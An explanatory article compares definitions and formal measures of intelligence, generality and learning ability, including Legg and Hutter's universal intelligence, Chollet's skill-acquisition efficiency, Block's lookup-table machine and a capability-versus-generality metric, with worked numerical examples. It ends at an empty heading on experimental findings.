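# Intelligence and generality: whether a system can be highly intelligent without having general intelligence

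## What do intelligence, generality and learning ability mean?

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to use information to solve problems and reach goals. General intelligence is ability that extends across a wide range of tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all kinds of mental work. Whether something can be highly intelligent without having general intelligence depends partly on how minds and machines work and partly on what "intelligence" means, because people use the word for several properties that don't always occur together.

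A chess program can beat every human at chess but can do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that even the cleverest one could not find its way to city hall. An average adult plays chess poorly but can cook, drive, follow a quarrel and fill in a tax form. A beetle can cross broken ground, find food and a mate, and hide from birds. Most people would probably call the adult the most intelligent of the three, yet the program does something harder than any of the adult's tasks listed here.

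*Skill* is how well a system performs one particular task, and the program's skill at chess is enormous. *Capability* is how difficult the tasks are that a system can do. Someone can tie shoelaces perfectly and still never manage anything hard. *Generality* is how evenly a system's successes cover the range of tasks, up to a given difficulty. The difficulty limit matters because the beetle can do very little compared with the adult, but it copes with many different kinds of very easy tasks, so it can be called fairly general but not at all capable. Researchers have turned this idea into numerical measures. The chess program is the reverse, a *narrow system*, which performs well only within one task or a small family of tasks.

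*Learning ability* is how well a system turns new experience into new skill. It is distinct from the skill the system already has. A chess program that runs on fixed rules can be superhuman, yet it plays its thousandth game no better than its first. A six-year-old is worse than an adult at nearly everything, but is learning to read and perhaps picking up a second language.

The difficulty of a task has to be judged relative to something, usually people, so a task is considered hard if few people can do it. This standard works less well for machines and insects. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator. Beetles easily walk over rubble, a task roboticists have spent decades working on.

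Researchers associate "intelligence" with more than one of these properties. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers, mostly in language technology, machine learning and neuroscience, which criteria mattered for their own use of the word. About 86% chose generalization (handling new types of data and situations), 83% adaptability, 83% reasoning and 79% the acquisition of knowledge and skills. But 74% also chose solving specific problems in a familiar domain, the only one of these criteria that a chess program plainly meets. Respondents could choose any number of criteria, so at least 60% chose both generalization and familiar-domain problem solving. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped just after the questions about their background. Højer and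 colleagues take this as a hint that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists have long drawn a similar contrast within a single person. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental ability into *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized intelligence*, the use of stored knowledge and practised skills.

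A fluid test item might give the series 3, 4, 6, 9, 13 and ask for the next number. Few people have seen that series before, so the solver has to notice that the gaps grow by one each time and add 5 to get 18. A crystallized item might ask what "frugal" means. Answering it takes little thought but requires already knowing the word, since its meaning can't be worked out by reasoning.

Many problems can be solved with either approach. John Horn, Cattell's student, gave this example. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A person who knows school algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients, adds up *x* + 2 × (100 − *x*)/2, and finds that the *x* cancels to leave 100. A child who has never seen algebra might reason that if half of the two-legged patients wear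 two shoes and half wear none, they average one shoe each, the same as the one-legged patients, so there are 100 shoes. A tester cannot tell from the correct answer alone which method someone used. Cattell held that intelligence tests measure a mixture of the two abilities at every age.

Some of the early evidence for the split came from brain injury. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, shows from letters that Cattell took much of the idea from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who had tested surgical patients in Montreal in the late 1930s. Hebb reported that a brain-damaged adult might have a superior adult's vocabulary but a seven-year-old's memory for designs, whereas damage at birth held back both verbal and non-verbal abilities. He argued that people need intellectual power to find a good way of handling a problem but not to keep using it. An injured adult therefore keeps what Hebb called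 a "store of solutions", which someone injured at birth never builds. Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once grew.

According to Ghisletta and Lecerf's *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, later support for the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence has come mostly from statistical analysis of test scores and from studies of development. The two abilities age differently, for example. Cattell proposed that fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines. Later estimates put the peak nearer 27, while crystallized ability usually doesn't decline until about 65.

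Fluid intelligence is similar to learning ability, but it concerns how well someone solves the problem in front of them, while learning ability concerns what they can do afterwards that they could not do before. One person can solve a number series and remember nothing about it an hour later. Another can acquire a skill by slow drilling without ever showing much insight.

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill and not intelligence, since developers can produce skill with enough training data. Chilson and Schwitzgebel liken his distinction between success at specific tasks and adaptability to the one between crystallized and fluid intelligence. The comparison is useful but loose. A person's crystallized knowledge is good evidence of past fluid ability because that person had to acquire it, but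 a program may owe its knowledge to the ability of the engineers who wrote it in.

### A general method or a general set of skills

"General" is ambiguous too. *Some General Aspects of Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2016) distinguishes the generality of the mechanism behind intelligent behaviour from the generality of the skills that make up that behaviour. The mechanism might be a learning algorithm that works for many bodies and goals, while the skills are whatever the system can currently do.

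A system can have a general learning method without a wide set of skills, or the skills without the method. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one fairly general learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed its own training run, which produced a player for that game alone. Conversely, a company could hire a thousand teams to write a thousand separate programs and put them behind one menu. The bundle would have a wide set of skills but no general method. Mahmood objects to this engineering approach because the builders come to understand each problem, but nobody gets closer to a theory of intelligence.

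A test of existing skills might not distinguish a bundle of a thousand ready-made skills from a system that had learned the same skills for itself. A new task would show the difference. Some definitions of general intelligence therefore explicitly require learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from the 2007 book that popularized the term AGI. Under that definition, a system must learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. The *general intelligence* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, has a similar emphasis. It seeks to explain why people have mastered so many more fields for which they have no instinct than other animals have.

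Other definitions emphasize what a system can already do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system's mental abilities to be at least as wide-ranging and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and its one-sentence definition doesn't mention learning. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a middle position. They list learning as one of ten mental faculties, separate from memory and reasoning, and judge each faculty by results, whatever mechanism produces them. The thousand-program bundle would do badly on learning but might do well on several other faculties.

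How we define generality affects how we rank animals. Chimpanzees handle most of the kinds of situations they face, so someone who compares a species' existing skills with its everyday demands can call them about as general as humans, but less capable. Someone who counts the fields a species can learn, including farming and algebra, will call chimpanzees much less general, even if both people agree about what chimpanzees do.

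### Level and breadth as two axes

The usual way to separate these ideas is to use two axes, one for how well a system performs and one for how widely. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, first presented in 2023, does this. It grades performance against skilled adults, so that "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and applies the grades separately to narrow and general systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the framework classes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction, goes on a third axis.

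Level and breadth can be separate dimensions and still be correlated, as height and weight are. A stronger proposal is that they are orthogonal, so that any combination of the two is possible. If "intelligence" refers only to level, then AlphaGo is quite intelligent but very narrow, a person is intelligent and broad, and an insect is broad but not intelligent. On this view, a person with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but no more general.

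The proposal isn't literally true at the extremes, because a system with zero level succeeds at nothing and so has no breadth. Some kinds of breadth might also become possible only above a certain level, as when humans became able to pass knowledge down through language and so enter fields that no one could reach in a single lifetime. A combination can also be possible but require a lot of resources. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* argues that full generality takes more resources because a specialist can save them by exploiting patterns that recur in its own task.

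A system can still combine a high level with low breadth, as the chess program does. A finding that level and breadth usually rise together would not rule this out, because the proposal is only about which combinations can exist.

There is a rival account of the everyday word. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI progress, has suggested that what people commonly mean by "intelligence" is level multiplied by breadth:

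everyday intelligence = level × breadth

Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, with invented values for the two contestants:

| | Level | Breadth | Level × breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Average adult | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If intelligence is level alone, the program wins by 0.9 to 0.5, and a system can be highly intelligent without having general intelligence. If intelligence is the product, the adult scores more than five times as high as the program. Better chess would not rescue the program, since even a perfect level of 1.0 would lift its score only to 0.05. A product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smaller of them, so no narrow system can score high, and the answer to the same question becomes no. (That assumes general intelligence requires only breadth. If it also requires learning ability, a broad and skilled system that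 never learned anything new could have a high product and still lack general intelligence.)

Multiplication is only one way to combine the two numbers. A plain average gives the program 0.475 and the adult 0.5, which is nearly a tie. If level counts for 60% and breadth for 40%, the program scores higher, 0.56 to 0.5. The AGI score proposed in *A Definition of AGI* adds up ten equally weighted components, so a system with a perfect score on one and zero on the rest would get 10%. The breadth figure is also uncertain, because it depends on whether chess counts as one kind of task or several. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to every attempt to reduce intelligence to one number, arguing that for any scoring model there will be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

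This seems right as an objection to the decimals, but it is a weaker objection to Barnett's suggestion as an account of how people talk. That account requires only that people be less willing to call a system intelligent when its breadth is close to zero, however high its level. This would explain why many people hesitate to call a chess program intelligent at all. A survey could test whether people in general use the word that way. The answers that Højer and colleagues collected give the idea some support but don't settle it, since a list of ticked criteria does not show how the respondents would combine them.

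### Which part of the dispute is about words

A person who calls the chess program highly intelligent and a person who denies it may agree on everything the program can and cannot do. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some term. In the standard example, from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him, and bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two senses of "go round".

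Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state a disagreement. A variant gives each side its own version of the word. If intelligence₁ means level and intelligence₂ means level times breadth, both people can agree that the program has a lot of intelligence₁ and very little intelligence₂, which settles that part of their dispute. Chalmers points out that a word's meaning still matters in practice when a law or a contract depends on it, and this could apply to a contract that mentioned AGI.

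Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that people who evaluate AI systems ask how generally and reliably a model performs instead of whether it is intelligent. They think evaluators can observe that a system succeeds at many tasks without claiming that some hidden trait inside it explains the success. As part of their case, they show that language models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, poorly predicted which models people preferred to use. This is fairly weak evidence against a common trait, since people can prefer a model for its manner or speed. Whether such a trait exists is still a real question, and people can debate it without using the word "intelligence".

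Other questions can also be asked without the word "intelligence". Do people who do well on one kind of mental test do well on the rest, and does a single statistical factor (the *g* factor) account for the pattern? If so, does the same hold for machines, which need not be built the way evolution built people? Does training a system hard on one task make it better or worse at others? And can a system keep a wide range of abilities at a high level after it stops learning? People who use "intelligence" for level and those who use it for the product could run the same experiments on all these questions and would have to accept the same results.

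## How do formal definitions of intelligence answer the question?

A formal definition specifies how level, breadth and learning combine, so anyone can work out what it implies for the chess program, at least in a simplified case. The chess program scores low under all of the best-known definitions, but for different reasons, and a different kind of narrow system can score very well under one of them.

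### Expected reward over all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed dozens of informal definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program.

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. With fair coins, it should always guess 1. With heavily biased coins, it should guess 0 or 2, but it isn't told about the bias and has to work it out from the results. The definition doesn't explicitly require learning, but an agent that can't learn will do badly in any environment whose rules it has to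 discover.

Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
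- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits is likely to print them.

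The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Given the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone predicts 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but a test-taker who answered 58 would get no credit. If preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward that preference on average, and it does when simple environments get more weight. Uneven weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to the measure, because those theorems concern averages taken evenly over all possible problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good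 decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

The weights greatly affect a specialist's score. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 10 bits. A specialist collects the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist collects half the reward in each.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
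|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | about 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | about 0.001 | about 0.375 |

The generalist scores more than 380 times as high. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is like the specialist. Describing the rules of chess takes a program far longer than 10 bits, so even perfect chess adds almost nothing to the sum, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner would be very bad at chess, but it would learn simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

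Deep Blue scores badly because chess takes a long program to describe and it fails in nearly all the environments with shorter programs. Narrowness alone doesn't explain the low score, since a specialist that was perfect in only the 1-bit environment would score 0.5 in the toy case and beat the generalist. The weights don't follow difficulty either. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a complicated structure that is still very easy, because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

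### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. We can build a new machine around the original reference machine from the toy case so that it first reads one bit of every program. If that bit is 0, the new machine runs a built-in copy of the specialist's environment. If the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the program to the original machine. The new machine can still run everything the original could, but each program needs one extra bit.

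The generalist's two easy environments now have complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and the specialist's has a complexity of 1 bit. The weights become 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.44, so their order reverses, although neither has changed its behaviour.

Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which matters little in most work on complexity. But here K is an exponent, so when the specialist's environment became 9 bits simpler, its weight grew by a factor of 512. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine as the right one.

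An agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. But a given version of AIXI always takes the same first action, so an environment can be defined that gives no reward, ever, after that action and full reward after any other. If the measure uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

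A similar trick can raise a score. For any behaviour a computer could carry out, one can define an environment that runs normally while the agent sticks to that behaviour and permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. With enough weight on this environment, the behaviour scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that the behaviour could be doing nothing or playing chess as Deep Blue does, and they conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

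Leike and Hutter call these rigged machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One earlier attempt looked for a stable distribution over machines, using the probability that one machine will simulate another, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from some agreed machine, but this leaves open which machine to agree on.

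For the chess program, this result is probably less damaging than it sounds. Unless a machine was built for the purpose, it is hard to think of one on which chess is simpler than "repeat whatever worked last time". Legg and Hutter also report that the ranking of their simple agents did not depend much on which natural machine was chosen. A narrow system will therefore probably score low on any machine that people choose without that system in mind. But this verdict relies on a shared sense of which machines are natural, which the formula can't provide.

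No program can compute the exact score, because none can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", so a computer can approach the value but never finish calculating it. They also note that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

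In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, calls Legg and Hutter's idea the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Optimization power is roughly how strongly a system steers the future toward the outcomes it aims for. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in October 2008 that optimization power isn't enough for intelligence, and proposed the narrower definition "efficient cross-domain optimization".

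A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Yudkowsky groups Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver. Kasparov could have beaten it by knocking it off the table. That takes very little optimization power, but it belongs to a domain in which Deep Blue could not model or resist anything.

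This definition requires "cross-domain" optimization, so a system that optimizes within a single domain is by definition not intelligent, however powerful it is there. Yudkowsky would still say that Deep Blue has a lot of optimization power over chess boards, so his disagreement with people who call it highly intelligent is largely verbal in Chalmers's sense.

The answer depends on how people count domains, as it does with any measure of breadth. Yudkowsky treats breadth as a matter of degree and doesn't set a threshold. In his view, people can work across many more domains than Deep Blue, but their range is still limited.

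"Efficient" adds another requirement. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a discussion post on LessWrong, summarizes it as dividing optimization power by the resources a system needs, or by the optimization that had already gone into the system. Yudkowsky's example is biological evolution, which works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but only through millions of real trials. He treats it as the limiting case of design with zero intelligence.

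Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat had a human's ability to learn and solve problems, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This argument is more persuasive for brain size than for experience. A rat that needed a thousand lifetimes to learn what a child learns in a week would seem less intelligent than the child, even if both ended up equally capable. Legg and Hutter's measure partly captures this difference, because a slow learner collects less reward while learning.

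### How much information a skill costs

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses experience to acquire new skills. The main argument for this definition is that developers can give skill to a system with very little intelligence by supplying either priors or data.

Priors are what a system knows or assumes about a task before it has any experience of it. Deep Blue's skill came almost entirely from priors, because its engineers wrote in what it needed to know about chess. Chollet imagines the opposite extreme, a program with a table that stores a vast number of game situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough entries, the program could master any video game, since developers can generate as much play as they like. But it can handle only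 situations that closely resemble stored ones, and adding more entries doesn't make it better at generalizing.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, comes fairly close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level found strategies that beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

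People tend to overlook this problem because a strong human chess player must have learned the game, whereas a program's skill may come from its engineers. Chollet says that a hand-written program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

The argument shows that skill is poor evidence of learning ability in a machine, but not that "intelligence" has to mean learning ability. Someone who uses the word to mean level of skill could accept every step and reply that IBM's engineers produced some intelligence. Chollet doesn't really deny this. He says that many definitions may be valid and that this one is meant to be useful for research.

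The formal version separates the system that learns from the program it produces for a particular task. Chollet calls the learner the "intelligent system" and its product a "skill program". Roughly, each task contributes this much to the learner's score:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over all the tasks in its scope. (The full formula also sums over the possible courses of training, weighted by their probability, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time loses credit.) Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level of performance the evaluator requires. The other terms need more explanation:

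- Scope is the set of tasks over which the evaluator measures the system.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from the training. Take the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Given that program and the system's starting state, how much more program does it take to build one that passes the test? Generalization difficulty is that extra length divided by the length of the shortest program that passes. If the training solution already passes, the difficulty is 0.
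- Priors are the share of the test solution that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up over all the steps and divided by the length of the solution. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, because the repeated information is no longer new to it. A slow learner that has not yet absorbed the information pays for it again each time.

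Deep Blue scores about zero on this formula, even if chess is the only task in the scope. It contained its chess solution from the start, so its priors are close to 1 and its generalization difficulty, which is the formula's numerator, is close to 0.

Suppose two systems reach equal skill at the same task, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. In this invented example, value and skill are both 1, generalization difficulty is 0.5 and priors are 0.1. Each of the ten examples supplies 0.04 of the solution, so the first system's experience is 0.4. The ten million examples contain much less that is new and relevant, an average of 0.000002 each, so the second system's experience is 20.

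| | Priors + experience | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ten million examples | 20.1 | about 0.025 |

The first system scores about 40 times as high, although the two would tie on a test of final skill. The formula counts relevant new information rather than examples, so the ratio is not a million to one. In practice the ratio would probably be higher than 40, since ten million examples would include many situations like those in the test, which would lower the second system's generalization difficulty.

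### A narrow system within its own scope

Chollet's formula doesn't require a wide scope. It takes an average and not a total, so a scope of three tasks can produce as high a score as a scope of three thousand. If the scope is board games, a program that can learn any new board game to expert standard from twenty practice games, but can't learn anything else, might score higher than any human. This program would be a narrow system that was highly intelligent within its scope.

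If the scope were a hundred equally valuable tasks of which only five were board games, the program would get nothing for the other 95, and its score would fall to a twentieth of what it was. Chollet accepts that the score depends on the scope in this way. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree that depends partly on how broad the scope is, and people choose the scope according to what they care about. A fair comparison of two systems therefore needs a shared set of tasks that both can learn and a fixed level of skill that both can reach.

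Yudkowsky's definition excludes every system confined to one domain, including the board-game learner. Chollet's excludes Deep Blue because it doesn't learn, but counts the board-game learner as intelligent within board games. Legg and Hutter's measure would give both programs low scores on an ordinary reference machine, though the learner would probably score somewhat higher because it can collect rewards in more environments.

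Chollet's formula also does not reward learning that carries over from one task to the next. For simplicity, it returns the system to its starting state before each new task, so a system could forget everything it had learned as soon as a task ended without lowering its score. Chollet notes that researchers could extend the framework to include such learning.

Exact scores can't be calculated here either, because the formula uses the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. Those lengths also depend on a reference machine. Chollet's practical substitute is the ARC puzzles, which rely on only a few basic priors.

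### A machine that looks up its answers

If narrow skill can come from storage, perhaps broad skill can too. The philosopher Ned Block described such a case in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which argued against the idea that sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. That idea is associated with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

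Block's programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and typing takes time. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

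This machine could talk sensibly about tax law, grief or chess openings, so its conversation has great breadth. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is search a list. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that exact pun. Block doesn't apply this objection to a machine whose designers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. That machine would produce answers nobody had thought of in advance, and the intelligence it showed would be its own.

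Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other. He appears to play brilliantly but needs to know almost nothing about chess.

The formal definitions differ more sharply over Block's machine than over Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter prove that a table storing AIXI's actions for enough opening steps can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Block's table does very badly on Yudkowsky's definition because it uses an absurd amount of resources and its programmers did nearly all the work beforehand. Like Deep Blue, it scores about zero on Chollet's definition because the solution was there from the start.

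An obvious reply is that no such table could physically exist. Block roughly estimates that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, of which perhaps 10^15 make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot use this point to defend Turing. They argue that Turing never defined thinking and needed to claim only that a machine which passed the test in the actual world would think.

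Block anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means, and a single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Someone could repair the definition by adding that the machine must avoid an explosion in the computing resources it needs, but Block replies that this concedes his main point, which is that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

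Other critics question whether the machine is as stupid as Block says. McDermott points out that nobody would have to think up the answers, because an automatic procedure could convert an intelligent program into an equivalent table. Anyone who credited the original program with a mind should then credit the table with one too, which makes the comparison with a toaster less obvious. Still, the intelligence would have come from the original program, and the lookup would add none. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

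Block's argument seems to succeed against a definition based purely on behaviour, but the reply about size matters more when judging real systems. A small computer file can hold a good move for every position in noughts and crosses, so perfect play is almost no evidence of reasoning. No file could hold a sensible answer to everything a person might say in an hour. A real machine that converses well on any subject must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. That method might be reasoning, or a mixture of stored answers and shallow tricks, which Block suggested as an easier way to imitate an ordinary person.

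## Can generality be measured apart from capability?

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's each produce a single number. A system that solves many kinds of easy task could get the same number as one that solves a few kinds of hard task. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues instead propose one number for capability and another for generality. They tried both on people, other animals and computer programs.

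### Why the usual statistics fall short

Psychologists usually argue for general intelligence from the *g* factor, which they derive from correlations between people's test scores. These correlations describe a group, so a strong *g* factor doesn't tell us which members are generalists. Psychologists can also estimate a *g* score for each person, but this measures how much of the shared ability the person has. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, points out that two people can have the same *g* score when one does well on everything and the other has much more uneven results.

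Relying on groups is more of a problem with machines, because programs have no natural population. Anyone can make a thousand copies of a program that solves only one small set of hard problems. If the copies outnumber the other programs in a sample, they become the norm and the others look like specialists.

A simpler approach is to call an individual general if its scores vary little across tasks. Suppose one agent scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75 on five tasks, while another scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, and the first agent seems more general because its scores are steadier, but this assumes that the tasks are about equally hard. If the third task is far harder than the others, the second agent may be able to do every task up to a certain difficulty.

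Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which low variance wrongly suggests that one agent is more general than another. Two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly across six tasks. The variance of their task scores is 0.016 for one agent and 0.203 for the other. The low-variance agent gets something right in every task, but it makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and misses every question in one subject area. The high-variance agent is consistently good on the easy questions, and its results fall sharply on the harder ones. Grouping the questions by subject instead would expose the low-variance agent's gap, so the variance depends partly on how the tester groups the questions.

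### Building the two measures

On this account, an agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and fails only above it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give every task a difficulty, *h*. This can come from the task itself, such as the number of things to remember, or from other agents' results, such as the share of people who fail.
2. For each difficulty, find the share of tasks that the agent solves, ψ(h), which runs from 0 to 1. Plotting ψ(h) against *h* gives a curve that usually slopes downwards.
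3. Capability is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
4. The first moment is M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh. It adds up the same successes but multiplies each by its difficulty, so successes on hard tasks count for more.
5. Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is its reciprocal, 1/S.

The formula for spread compares the agent with an ideal one of equal capability. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing beyond it, its capability is *c* and its first moment is c²/2, so twice the first moment equals the capability squared and the spread is zero. Replacing a success on an easy task with one on a harder task raises the first moment but leaves capability unchanged, so the spread grows.

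Three agents attempt tasks whose difficulty ranges from 0 to 10. Ann solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder. Ben solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Cal solves every task above difficulty 5 and none easier. All three have a capability of 5.

| | First moment | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Ben | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
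| Cal | 37.5 | √(75 − 25) ≈ 7.1 | about 0.14 | −1 |

The last column gives generality on a fixed scale. For a capability of 5, a flat curve like Ben's has a squared spread of 25, and the worst possible curve, Cal's, has 50. Normalising an agent's squared spread means subtracting 25, dividing by 25 (the gap between Ben and Cal), taking the square root and reversing the sign. The published formula uses an ordinary square root, which has no real value for Ann, so the root has to keep the sign of the number inside it. An agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty gets 0, and one that does better on easy tasks gets more than 0.

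If Ann improved until she could solve everything up to difficulty 8, her capability would rise to 8 and her spread would stay at zero. An agent that solved everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would also be fully general, much like the beetle. High generality makes an agent predictable. If we know that Ann solved a task of difficulty 4, we know that she can solve all the easier ones. Of two fully general agents, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

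A chess program shows how this kind of capability differs from reaching a very high level in one field. Suppose that chess makes up 5% of the tasks at every difficulty, and that the program solves all of those and nothing else. It succeeds at tasks of difficulty 10, yet its capability is only 0.5, because all the tasks it fails reduce the area under the curve. Its spread is about 2.2, which gives it a raw generality of 0.46, more than twice Ben's, even though Ben solves ten times as many tasks. Normalised generality avoids this by giving both of them 0, but the program's capability is still low. With a broad enough set of tasks, a narrow system can't have high capability in this sense, however well it does in its own field. An agent can have high capability and low generality only if it solves a large share of the tasks while failing some of the easy ones.

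### What the experiments found

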